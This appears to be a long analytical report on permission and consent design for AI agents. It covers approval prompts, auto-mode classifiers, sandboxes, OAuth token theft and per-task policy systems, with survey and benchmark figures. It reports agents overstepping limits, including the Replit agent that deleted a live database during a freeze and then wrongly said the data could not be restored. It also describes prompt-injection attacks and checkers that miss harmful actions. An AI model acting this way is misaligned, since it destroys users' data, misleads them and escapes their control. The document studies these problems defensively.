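Defenders of broad consent reply that people can also exercise autonomy by delegating. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) argued that broad consent, with competent ethics review and good information for participants, is better than constantly involving them. They worried that dynamic consent would involve people in many trivial decisions. But delegation depends on trusting the committee, and UK Biobank's volunteers had delegated to an organisation that didn't check what left its platform.

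Part of the argument against repeated consent is that it can bias the data. If the frailest stroke patients are missing from a training set, a model may underestimate the danger for the people who most need the prediction. Researchers can give more weight to groups that rarely answer, but this corrects only for differences they have measured. Supporters of consent can fairly reply that patients don't owe researchers a complete dataset, and that a biased sample can still answer some questions. A study of how a gene affects a protein may need fewer frail patients than a study of how many people die.

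Asking patients to approve each request also raises the question of whether they have a real choice. Someone who gets a request every three days will probably develop approval fatigue. Most people won't answer, so the system needs a rule for silence. Treating silence as refusal would leave researchers without data on much of the population, while treating it as consent would create an opt-out system that sends patients frequent emails.

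A workable compromise would be to ask patients only about uses they are unlikely to expect, such as releasing a trained model to a company. Patients could look up which ordinary projects had used their record. The European rules already require a public list of projects. Matching it to individual patients would take more work, and the body doing the matching would have to know which pseudonymised record belonged to which patient.

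## Coding agents: asking the user before each action

Coding agents can ask programmers for approval every few seconds, while researchers who asked a patient about every project might do so every few days. Several companies and universities have measured how programmers respond to these requests.

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software. Suppose a hospital analyst asks one to find out why a report on missed appointments is wrong. A language model chooses a first step, such as opening a file. A program on the analyst's computer carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. This repeats until the task is finished. Unless it is restricted, the agent can do whatever the analyst could do on that computer, which may include changing the live appointments database.

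### How the software decides whether to ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally relied on asking. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the agent could read files freely but needed permission to change them or run most commands. In outline, the software applied three rules:

1. If an action only reads or searches files, it goes ahead.
2. If it is a command on an approved list, it goes ahead. Anthropic put some harmless commands on the list, and users can add their own.
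3. Otherwise the agent stops, the screen shows the proposed action, and the user allows or refuses it.

The third rule is per-query approval, with the user as both principal and reviewer.

Users can also switch to another mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists six, including one that accepts file edits, one for planning before any work starts, and one that bypasses the prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic made this the default mode for most subscribers in August 2026 and has since extended it to every plan. Much of the evidence about prompts therefore comes from a mode that new users now have to choose.

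A sandbox lets an agent work without asking before each action, while the operating system confines it to certain folders and internet addresses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this as the default for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which normally has no internet access and can change files only in the current project. Codex asks the user when it needs to go beyond these limits. A sandbox therefore combines standing access within a narrow scope with case-by-case approval for each action outside it.

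### One session of 40 actions

Suppose the analyst's agent requests 40 actions. It makes 18 reads and searches, 10 edits to project files, and 8 test runs. The other four reach outside the project. The agent downloads two software packages, looks up a manual online, and tries to delete a table of old appointments from the live database, though the analyst never asked for the deletion.

| Setting | Nobody reviews | Classifier reviews | Analyst reviews |
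|---|---|---|---|
| Manual prompts | 18 | 0 | 22 |
| Sandbox, with prompts at its boundary | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| Auto mode | 28 | 12 | 0, unless the classifier blocks something |
| Bypass | 40 | 0 | 0 |

With manual prompts, the request to delete the table is one of 22, among edits and test runs that look similar. With the sandbox, it is one of four requests. In auto mode, the classifier allows or blocks the deletion. In bypass mode, the table is deleted before the analyst knows about it.

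These counts are made up, but the 82% fall, from 22 prompts to four, is close to the 84% reduction that Anthropic reported from sandboxing in its own internal use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions (7.2%) needed to leave the sandbox.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, points out that every product that approves actions automatically inside a sandbox relies on someone having put the sandbox's boundary in the right place. If the hospital's sandbox allows connections to the live database, the deletion goes through without the user being asked.

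### What users do with the requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its newer post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain in either post how it counted, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that users have become less careful.

Many users also stop the requests from appearing. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. OpenAI also found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff allowed every command that began with "python". These users have turned case-by-case approval into standing access, without the limits an organisation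 would normally set when granting it on purpose.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how users' oversight of agents changes with experience. New users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for beginners.

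Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It acknowledged that some people may just be adjusting a product that, at the time, asked about each action by default. People who dislike constant prompts may also be more likely to keep using the product once they find the automatic setting. Watching works well for stopping an agent that is spending an hour on the wrong approach, but it offers almost no protection against a command that deletes a table in under a second.

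For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving requests defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

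Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was almost as high, 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Careful code review can still miss a deleted table or a leaked password, because neither has to leave a trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most had no systematic way to detect misuse afterwards.

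Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### What phones had already shown

Phone makers had the same problem a decade earlier. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions during installation, and the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation, and 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

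Asking phone users to approve every use of a permission would have been unworkable. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for about a week and recorded apps using permissions 27 million times. That is more than once per person per second, day and night. About three-quarters of these uses happened while the app wasn't visible on the screen. Still, participants said they would have liked to block over a third of the requests.

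Android later adopted a compromise, in which the phone asks the user the first time an app requests something such as their location and then reuses the answer. Wijesekera and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested this with 131 people. The first answer matched what people wanted on later occasions about 85% of the time. Software that also used information about circumstances, such as what the person was doing with the phone, predicted their wishes about 97% of the time.

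Coding agents offer a similar compromise when they let a user click "don't ask again". It probably works less well for them, because an agent's commands vary more than an app's requests for a user's location. A user who allows one harmless Python program can't tell from it whether the next one will be harmless too.

### What a 97% approval rate proves

An approval rate of 97% may mean that many users are clicking without reading, as Anthropic suggests. But a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, as in the earlier catch-rate model. OpenAI's automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, yet it approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

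Anthropic's somewhat better argument is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude, its AI model, presents, so they evidently read some of what appears on the screen. But people can reject a plan because it is clumsy or not what they had in mind, which has little to do with danger.

Anthropic also planted dangerous requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers refused it 143 times.

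Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a different experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

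| Experiment | Who decided | Improper actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testers answering prompts | 13.6% |
| Anthropic | Auto mode, on the same commands | 89% |
| Yan | People asked about all 18 actions | 60% |
| Yan | People asked about 10 actions that a model had picked out | 54% |
| Yan | People who had written their own rules | 40% |

The first and third rows are, by coincidence, close to the catch rates invented for the earlier model, which were 10% for a tired reviewer and 60% for an attentive one. Yan's participants had an easier job than a programmer does. They read descriptions in plain English, answered at most 18 requests, and saw an improper one every two or three requests. But the 60% slightly understates their caution. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider harmful, and 88% of the participants who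 were asked about everything allowed it. They stopped the other six actions 68% of the time.

Fatigue explains only part of the poor result in Anthropic's experiment. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even fresh testers missed about five out of six. They may have been careless because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. They may also not have understood what they were reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports the second explanation. It covers 290 reports of problems with agents and people's files, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. Such a prompt typically shows a command but not which files it will change.

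If poor understanding is the main problem, asking less often won't solve it. Yan's results are consistent with this, though the sessions were too short to produce much fatigue. In the second group, a model handled eight harmless actions, so participants made 10 decisions instead of 18, but they stopped slightly fewer improper actions.

Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the improper requests that reached them. Yan's experiment doesn't establish why, but perhaps people who had just written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk.

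Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose their own modes and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs.

### Letting a model approve instead

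Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to stop what it calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted. Its internal log includes agents that deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction and attempted changes to a live database. The system handles an action in stages:

1. Reads, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
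2. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable.
3. A fast filter gives a yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. If the classifier still objects, the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

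The slower stage makes auto mode much less annoying and somewhat less safe. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real overeager actions, adding the slower stage raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share for both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

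In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A request to "clean up" some proposed changes, for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

Few people seem to do that. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their check to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

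OpenAI's version, Auto-review, examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and asked the user about the other three. In testing, Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it guarantees nothing and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

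The companies' figures look optimistic compared with the results of an independent test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 128 routine jobs, such as cancelling tasks on a server or deleting old files, and counted how often each agent's automatic checker approved an action outside the limits of the job.

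| Agent | Improper actions approved | Proper actions blocked | Improper actions approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an earlier outside test in which auto mode missed up to 81% of improper actions. In that test, 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier.

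Yang and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous jobs. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent deleted a colleague's. For 132 of the 143 improper actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up contained the rule that the action broke, so it seems unfair to blame a checker for not enforcing it. Stronger models didn't reliably do better, which makes sense if they lacked information.

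This favors asking the user, who may well know which files belong to a colleague. But asking works only if the prompt shows the owner's name and the user reads it. Users can also state the limits at the start. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence on what the agent could touch, the agents proposed no improper actions in 384 repeat runs, so the checkers had nothing to catch. However, the researchers took these sentences from their own answer key, and a busy user would probably leave something out.

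Codex's checker sometimes approved actions despite clear limits. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

Agents can also go wrong because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this with 720 attempts on each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. The classifier explains little of the difference, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models with no checker.

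### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. The agent could change both the program and its live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin's posts at the time are the main account of what happened.

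Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. A little over a week into the project, the agent anyway ran a command that deleted the live data. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent acknowledged the deletion and wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the rollback function and got the records back.

Lemkin knew what the agent had access to and had explicitly told it beforehand not to make the change. But that instruction was only a message in a conversation, and the software did not enforce it. Stopping the agent afterwards would not have recovered any records. Lemkin recovered the data because Replit had kept an earlier version, and he might have lost it if he had believed the agent's claim that it could not be restored.

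A prompt before the deletion would have given Lemkin a chance to stop it. Someone who has just declared a freeze is probably more alert than a paid tester, though that is far from certain after a week of approving an agent's commands. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes that relied less on anyone's attention. Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, so the same command would delete test data instead of live data. It would also make backups easier to restore and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

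## Assistants with lasting account access: the Drift token theft and personal agents

A coding agent usually works while its user is at the computer. An assistant that sorts email or watches for cancelled flights may run for months, mostly while the user is doing something else, so it needs access to the user's accounts that keeps working when the user isn't there to log in.

### From one click to lasting access

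Many services provide this through a standard called OAuth. Suppose someone wants an assistant to read their Gmail:

1. The user clicks "connect", and the assistant's software sends their browser to Google with a list of the permissions it wants, known as scopes.
2. The user signs in to Google, so the assistant never sees the password. A consent screen shows the assistant's name and the scopes.
3. If the user agrees, Google gives the assistant's maker an access token, a digital credential that lets software act on the account without the user logging in again. For software that has to work while the user is away, it adds a second credential, a refresh token.
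4. The software sends the access token with every request, and Google's computers check that it is valid and covers the request.
5. The access token expires, typically after about an hour. The software then uses the refresh token to get a new one, and the user doesn't notice anything.

A refresh token gives software standing access to an account after the user approves it once. If each access token lasts an hour, the software can use the refresh token to get 8,760 of them in a year without asking the user again. Many refresh tokens work until somebody revokes them.

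OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users to review the requested permissions before they agree, and warns that some providers let them approve several related services at once. But even careful users can choose only from the scopes the provider offers. Gmail has a scope for reading mail and another for sending it, but none for reading only the messages from an airline, so someone who wants help with flights has to give the assistant access to the whole inbox. Google Drive has a narrower scope that covers only files the user picks or the app creates.

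Harkous and colleagues (2016) analysed 100 popular Google Drive apps in *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* and found that around two-thirds had access to more data than they needed to function.

People also forget what they have allowed. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash et al., 2022) reports that 52% of 432 people surveyed remembered giving at least one outside app access to their Google account. When the researchers later checked the accounts of 214 of them, 67% had at least one such app. People who came back for the second survey may have differed from the rest, so the gap isn't an exact measure of forgetting.

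Neither study was about AI assistants. Excessive permissions would be harder to identify for an assistant than for a single-purpose tool like a PDF converter, because an assistant may have to help with anything.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft sells software to sales teams. Its AI chat agent, Drift, talks to visitors on other companies' websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, so Salesloft held tokens that gave access to hundreds of companies' records.

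Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, said an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. Nothing in these reports suggests that the chat agent misbehaved. The intruder didn't need the agent, because anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it.

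Google's threat researchers published the main report on what followed, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It describes an intruder who copied large amounts of data from many companies, including support cases and user details, then searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

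One affected company was Cloudflare, which helps run and protect websites. It had put Drift on its own site so that visitors could contact it. Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline that was accurate to the second, and together with Google's report it gives this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known thefts from Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | Intruder uses other Drift tokens to get into a few companies' email |
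| 12 August | Intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records |
| 17 August | Intruder copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the email thefts |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

The intruder had access to Cloudflare's records for about four and a half days before the main theft, and spent several hours studying how the company organised them. The copying took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The intruder took customers' contact details and whatever they had typed to the support team, but no attachments. Some customers had pasted passwords or keys into their messages. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of the access tokens it issues to customers, and replaced them all. It found no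 sign that anyone had misused them.

Cloudflare learned of the theft six days afterwards, and only because Salesforce and Salesloft told it. The intruder had deleted the export job, but Cloudflare still reconstructed the theft from its logs, and Google's researchers also reported that the logs had survived. Cloudflare now advises other companies to watch for logins from unfamiliar places and for large exports like the one in this theft. The intruder used an app that victims had already approved, which made the theft easier to overlook because a busy chat agent sends requests to Salesforce all day. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, went too far when it wrote that victims "could not detect the breach" for this reason.

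The mass revocation let Salesloft and Salesforce cut off every customer's Drift connection at once, including those of companies that didn't yet know they had a problem. But it covered only Salesforce, and Google revoked the email tokens separately after learning that the intruder had them too. Nobody could take back the text the intruder had copied, and a key in that text might keep working until somebody replaced it.

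Cloudflare's customers had the least control. They hadn't connected Drift to anything, and they learned 16 days after the theft that a stranger had their messages.

### What tighter permissions would have prevented

Narrower scopes would probably have prevented most of the damage at Cloudflare. A chat agent that passes on visitors' questions has to create a support case and perhaps look up the visitor's company, but it has no obvious need to read every old case. If the token had covered only new cases, a thief could have done little more than file false ones. Cloudflare now recommends giving outside apps the minimum access they need and never connecting them through an administrator's account. However, narrower scopes would also have kept Drift from learning from old cases, which some companies may have wanted.

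The email thefts show how much limiting access can help. The intruder could get into only the mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

Shorter token lifetimes are less certain to help. After the theft, Cloudflare started replacing its outside apps' secrets weekly. Had it done so earlier, there would have been about a 65% chance (4.5 days out of 7) that a replacement fell between the intruder's first login and the main theft. But the intruder could have copied everything on the first evening, or taken the new token if they were still inside Drift's systems. Expiry is more useful against forgotten tokens.

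Requiring staff to approve every use would have made the chat agent pointless, because someone would have had to respond each time a visitor typed a question. Requiring approval only for bulk exports would have been easy. A chat agent should almost never need one, so staff would have been unlikely to develop approval fatigue, and a request to export every support case on a Sunday would have stood out.

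Salesforce, which held the data, would have had to require such an approval. If Drift's own software had asked for permission, the thief could have bypassed it by using the token directly with Salesforce.

Cloudflare also recommends accepting a vendor's token only from known internet addresses and tying each session to one device. A thief elsewhere then couldn't use the token. The chat agent would keep its standing access without requiring anyone's attention, which makes these restrictions more attractive than another approval step.

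### How personal agents ask for permission

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, are intended to work without supervision. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes an assistant with its own computer that keeps working between conversations. Voorhees (2026), who tried a dot for a few days, reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that it started with no access to other tools and asked for each one when a task required it. Voorhees wrote that the requests felt natural and not like annoying interruptions. Because each request is tied to a task, people can see why the agent needs access, which they can't from a long list of scopes on the first day.

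A user who has connected an account can then choose how often ChatGPT asks before using it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings. Suppose ChatGPT has to arrange a dental appointment, and that it reads 30 emails, adds a calendar entry and sends one reply:

| Setting | What goes ahead without asking | Requests to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | Up to 32 |
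| Allow read actions | Reading | 2 |
| Allow low-risk actions | Anything ChatGPT treats as low-risk | Up to 2 |
| Allow all actions | Everything the app supports | 0 |

OpenAI doesn't offer the last setting as a general default, but users may be able to choose it for a particular app. Some approval requests include an "Always allow" button, so a user can create standing access while trying to answer a single request. OpenAI omits the button in employer-managed workspaces and for actions that need extra safety review.

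These settings control when ChatGPT asks for approval. According to OpenAI, changing them doesn't disconnect the app or revoke access that the user has already granted at the provider. A user who switches to "Always ask" therefore leaves the connection in place. To end it, the user has to disconnect the account in ChatGPT, and the provider may have its own page for removing access. If someone stole the token, as happened with Drift, "Always ask" wouldn't stop them from using it.

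Dots can also use websites that have no such connection, and since 2 December they have been able to sign in with the user's saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). If the password is in 1Password, a password manager, the AI model doesn't receive it. That protects the password but doesn't limit what the dot can do once signed in, because a signed-in browser usually has no scopes and the website treats the dot as the user.

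The rules for purchases are stricter. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reports that a dot can buy things for users in the United States through ChatGPT's Wallet feature, with their approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

The user can review a list of the dot's recent activity afterwards, and can pause the dot at any time. But Voorhees found in October that search didn't work on the conversation with a dot, so anyone looking for something from earlier in the day had to scroll back. This is a weakness for users trying to check what the dot did, such as when it emailed their landlord.

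Voorhees also compared dots with Muse, Meta's personal agent. A Muse can join the user's private network under its own identity, while a dot has to use one of the user's Macs at a time. Voorhees wanted a separate network identity for convenience, but it may also help with oversight. If an agent has its own entry on the network, the owner can presumably see what it connects to and remove it without disconnecting anything else.

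### Medical records

OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT on 23 July 2026, after announcing an earlier version, ChatGPT Health, that January. In the January design, Americans could link their medical records through a company called b.well and disconnect them at any time. Apps they had already connected to ChatGPT needed separate permission to work with their health information. This was sensible, because connecting a shopping app to an assistant doesn't imply consent for that app to see a diagnosis.

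ChatGPT's general settings suit medical records less well. "Allow read actions" lets the assistant read without asking and requires approval only for changes. That is about right for a calendar, where a wrong entry does more harm than the assistant seeing an appointment. With a psychiatric history, most patients would worry about the reading itself. OpenAI lists sharing health information among the actions that may need additional review, but an assistant can read a record without sharing it with anyone else.

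Disconnecting an account may also leave some of its information with the assistant. OpenAI says that if a user has turned on Memory, which lets ChatGPT remember things between conversations, ChatGPT may use some information from connected Google apps for personalisation. Memory and data retention have separate controls from the app permissions. Someone who disconnects Gmail after the assistant has read a letter from a clinic may therefore need to check Memory as well.

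Someone other than the patient may connect an assistant to the patient's medical records. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index lists a plugin for Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, among its tools for healthcare organisations. When a doctor connects an account, the doctor and the hospital decide what the assistant can read, and the patient may not know an assistant is involved. Even patients who connect their own records may reveal a parent's illness. Privacy International raised this problem about an earlier ChatGPT agent in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, and asked what happens to the data of a user's family or employer.

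### Acting while the user is away

The best argument for lasting access is that some tasks can't wait. Suppose an airline cancels a flight at two in the morning and the remaining seats will be gone by seven. An agent with access to the user's email and airline account could rebook at once, while one that has to ask before each step would need to wake the user first.

Even watching for the cancellation requires standing access. An agent that checks the inbox every 15 minutes would otherwise have to ask for approval 96 times a day, and nobody would answer that many requests when most checks find nothing new.

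xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has tried to combine the two designs in its own agent. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, an automatic review examines each action, most go ahead, and the user gets a request for the rest. The review takes into account what the user has asked for, but doesn't count text from an email or a web page as a request. This is a useful precaution against prompt injection.

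If the user is in the conversation, the approval request waits for an answer. If the agent started the work by itself, the request expires after about ten minutes, according to xAI. The time limit makes sense because a fare may double overnight, and a late approval would then authorize a different purchase from the one proposed. However, a user who is asleep will miss nearly every request, so the account stays safe but the user loses the booking.

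Users could deal with some of this by writing a rule in advance, such as permission to rebook a cancelled flight for up to £150 extra. But it isn't clear how well people write such rules. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules stopped fewer improper actions than those the software asked about everything. A safer rule might allow the agent to make only bookings that can be cancelled without charge, so that the user can still undo a bad choice made overnight.

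## Permissions set for each task by software

Software can write a new access policy for each task instead of relying on rules that users write in advance. The user states what they want done, the software works out the least access the task needs, and a checker compares every action with that policy. This applies case-by-case approval to whole tasks and gives standing access within each one, so the user doesn't face a prompt for every action, and the permission ends with the task.

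### The check

In outline, the checker allows a call to a tool, such as an email program, only if four conditions hold:

1. The tool is on the policy's list.
2. The call's arguments, such as the number of records to read, meet the policy's constraints.
3. Everyone who would receive the data may have it.
4. The policy has not expired.

Suppose a patient tells an assistant to "send my last three blood results to my new doctor". The software writes a policy that lets the assistant read those results, look up the new doctor, Dr Shah, in the patient's contacts, and send that doctor one message within the hour. The patient also has a fixed rule that health records never go to insurers.

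| Call the assistant proposes | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the three latest blood results | All four conditions hold | Allowed |
| Send the results to an insurer that asked for them by email | The recipient breaks a fixed rule | Refused |
| Read the patient's list of medicines, which Dr Shah's surgery has asked for | The tool isn't on the list, but the request fits the task | Put to the patient |

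The patient gets one question, and it is one they can answer.

Even a policy that fits a plan exactly may allow too much if the plan is bad. The assistant could attach the three files as they are, or upload them to a website that combines them into one document. Both plans finish the job, but the second also gives the results to the website's owner. In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) therefore argue that software should compare plans before it works out permissions.

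### Progent: rules that shrink unless someone approves

In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), a policy is a list of rules that each allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions. The checker applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It doesn't use AI, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Once the agent has found Dr Shah's address, for example, the model can limit outgoing messages to that address. But the model also reads emails and web pages, where an attacker may have hidden instructions.

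Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare a new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ replaces P automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P′ allows no calls that P didn't. Any other new policy needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, team chat and office work, with attackers' instructions planted in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an unprotected agent and 1.0% of the time with Progent, and the agent still completed about as many tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved malicious tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones.

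The researchers had software accept every expansion of the policy, so these results don't depend on a careful user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. Progent requires extra computation, because a model has to check after each tool call whether the policy needs to change.

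The main tests used GPT-4o, which is old by 2026 standards. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Permission systems have fewer attacks to block when the model is newer, at least in tests like these.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on correct policies, ignores attacks on what the agent writes, and may loosen its limits after reading malicious text. The objection about loosened limits applies mainly when software approves every expansion, or when a user does so without reading. The objection about what the agent writes is harder to answer. If a doctored web page leads the assistant to wrongly tell the patient that a result is normal, Progent can't block the reply, because it isn't a tool call.

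### Conseca: a policy written before the agent reads anything

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which a model writes the agent's policy once, before the agent starts. That model receives the user's request and some trusted context, such as email addresses, folder names and the date. It never receives the contents of an email, so a malicious email can't influence the policy. The model also gives a reason in plain English for each rule.

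Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 invented tasks involving files and email, and averaged the results of five runs:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, bans only deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, bans all changes | 0.0 |

Conseca lost some tasks by blocking harmless steps, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary in it.

The researchers also planted an email asking for messages about security problems to be forwarded to a colleague. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails. That is the right distinction, but one planted email is very little evidence about attacks in general.

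Keeping the model away from emails also prevents it from accounting for their contents. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in their manager's email, Conseca can't determine in advance which tools the agent will need. Progent can request a wider policy once the agent has opened the email.

### CaMeL: following the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. It then tracks each piece of data through the task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

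1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as a letter and extracts a particular value, such as an address.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy uses the tags to allow or refuse it.

Suppose a forged letter gives a false address for Dr Shah. The letter can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it, but it could still change where the results go. The policy can stop this at the fourth step, because the address came from an untrusted letter and belongs to someone who isn't an approved reader of the results.

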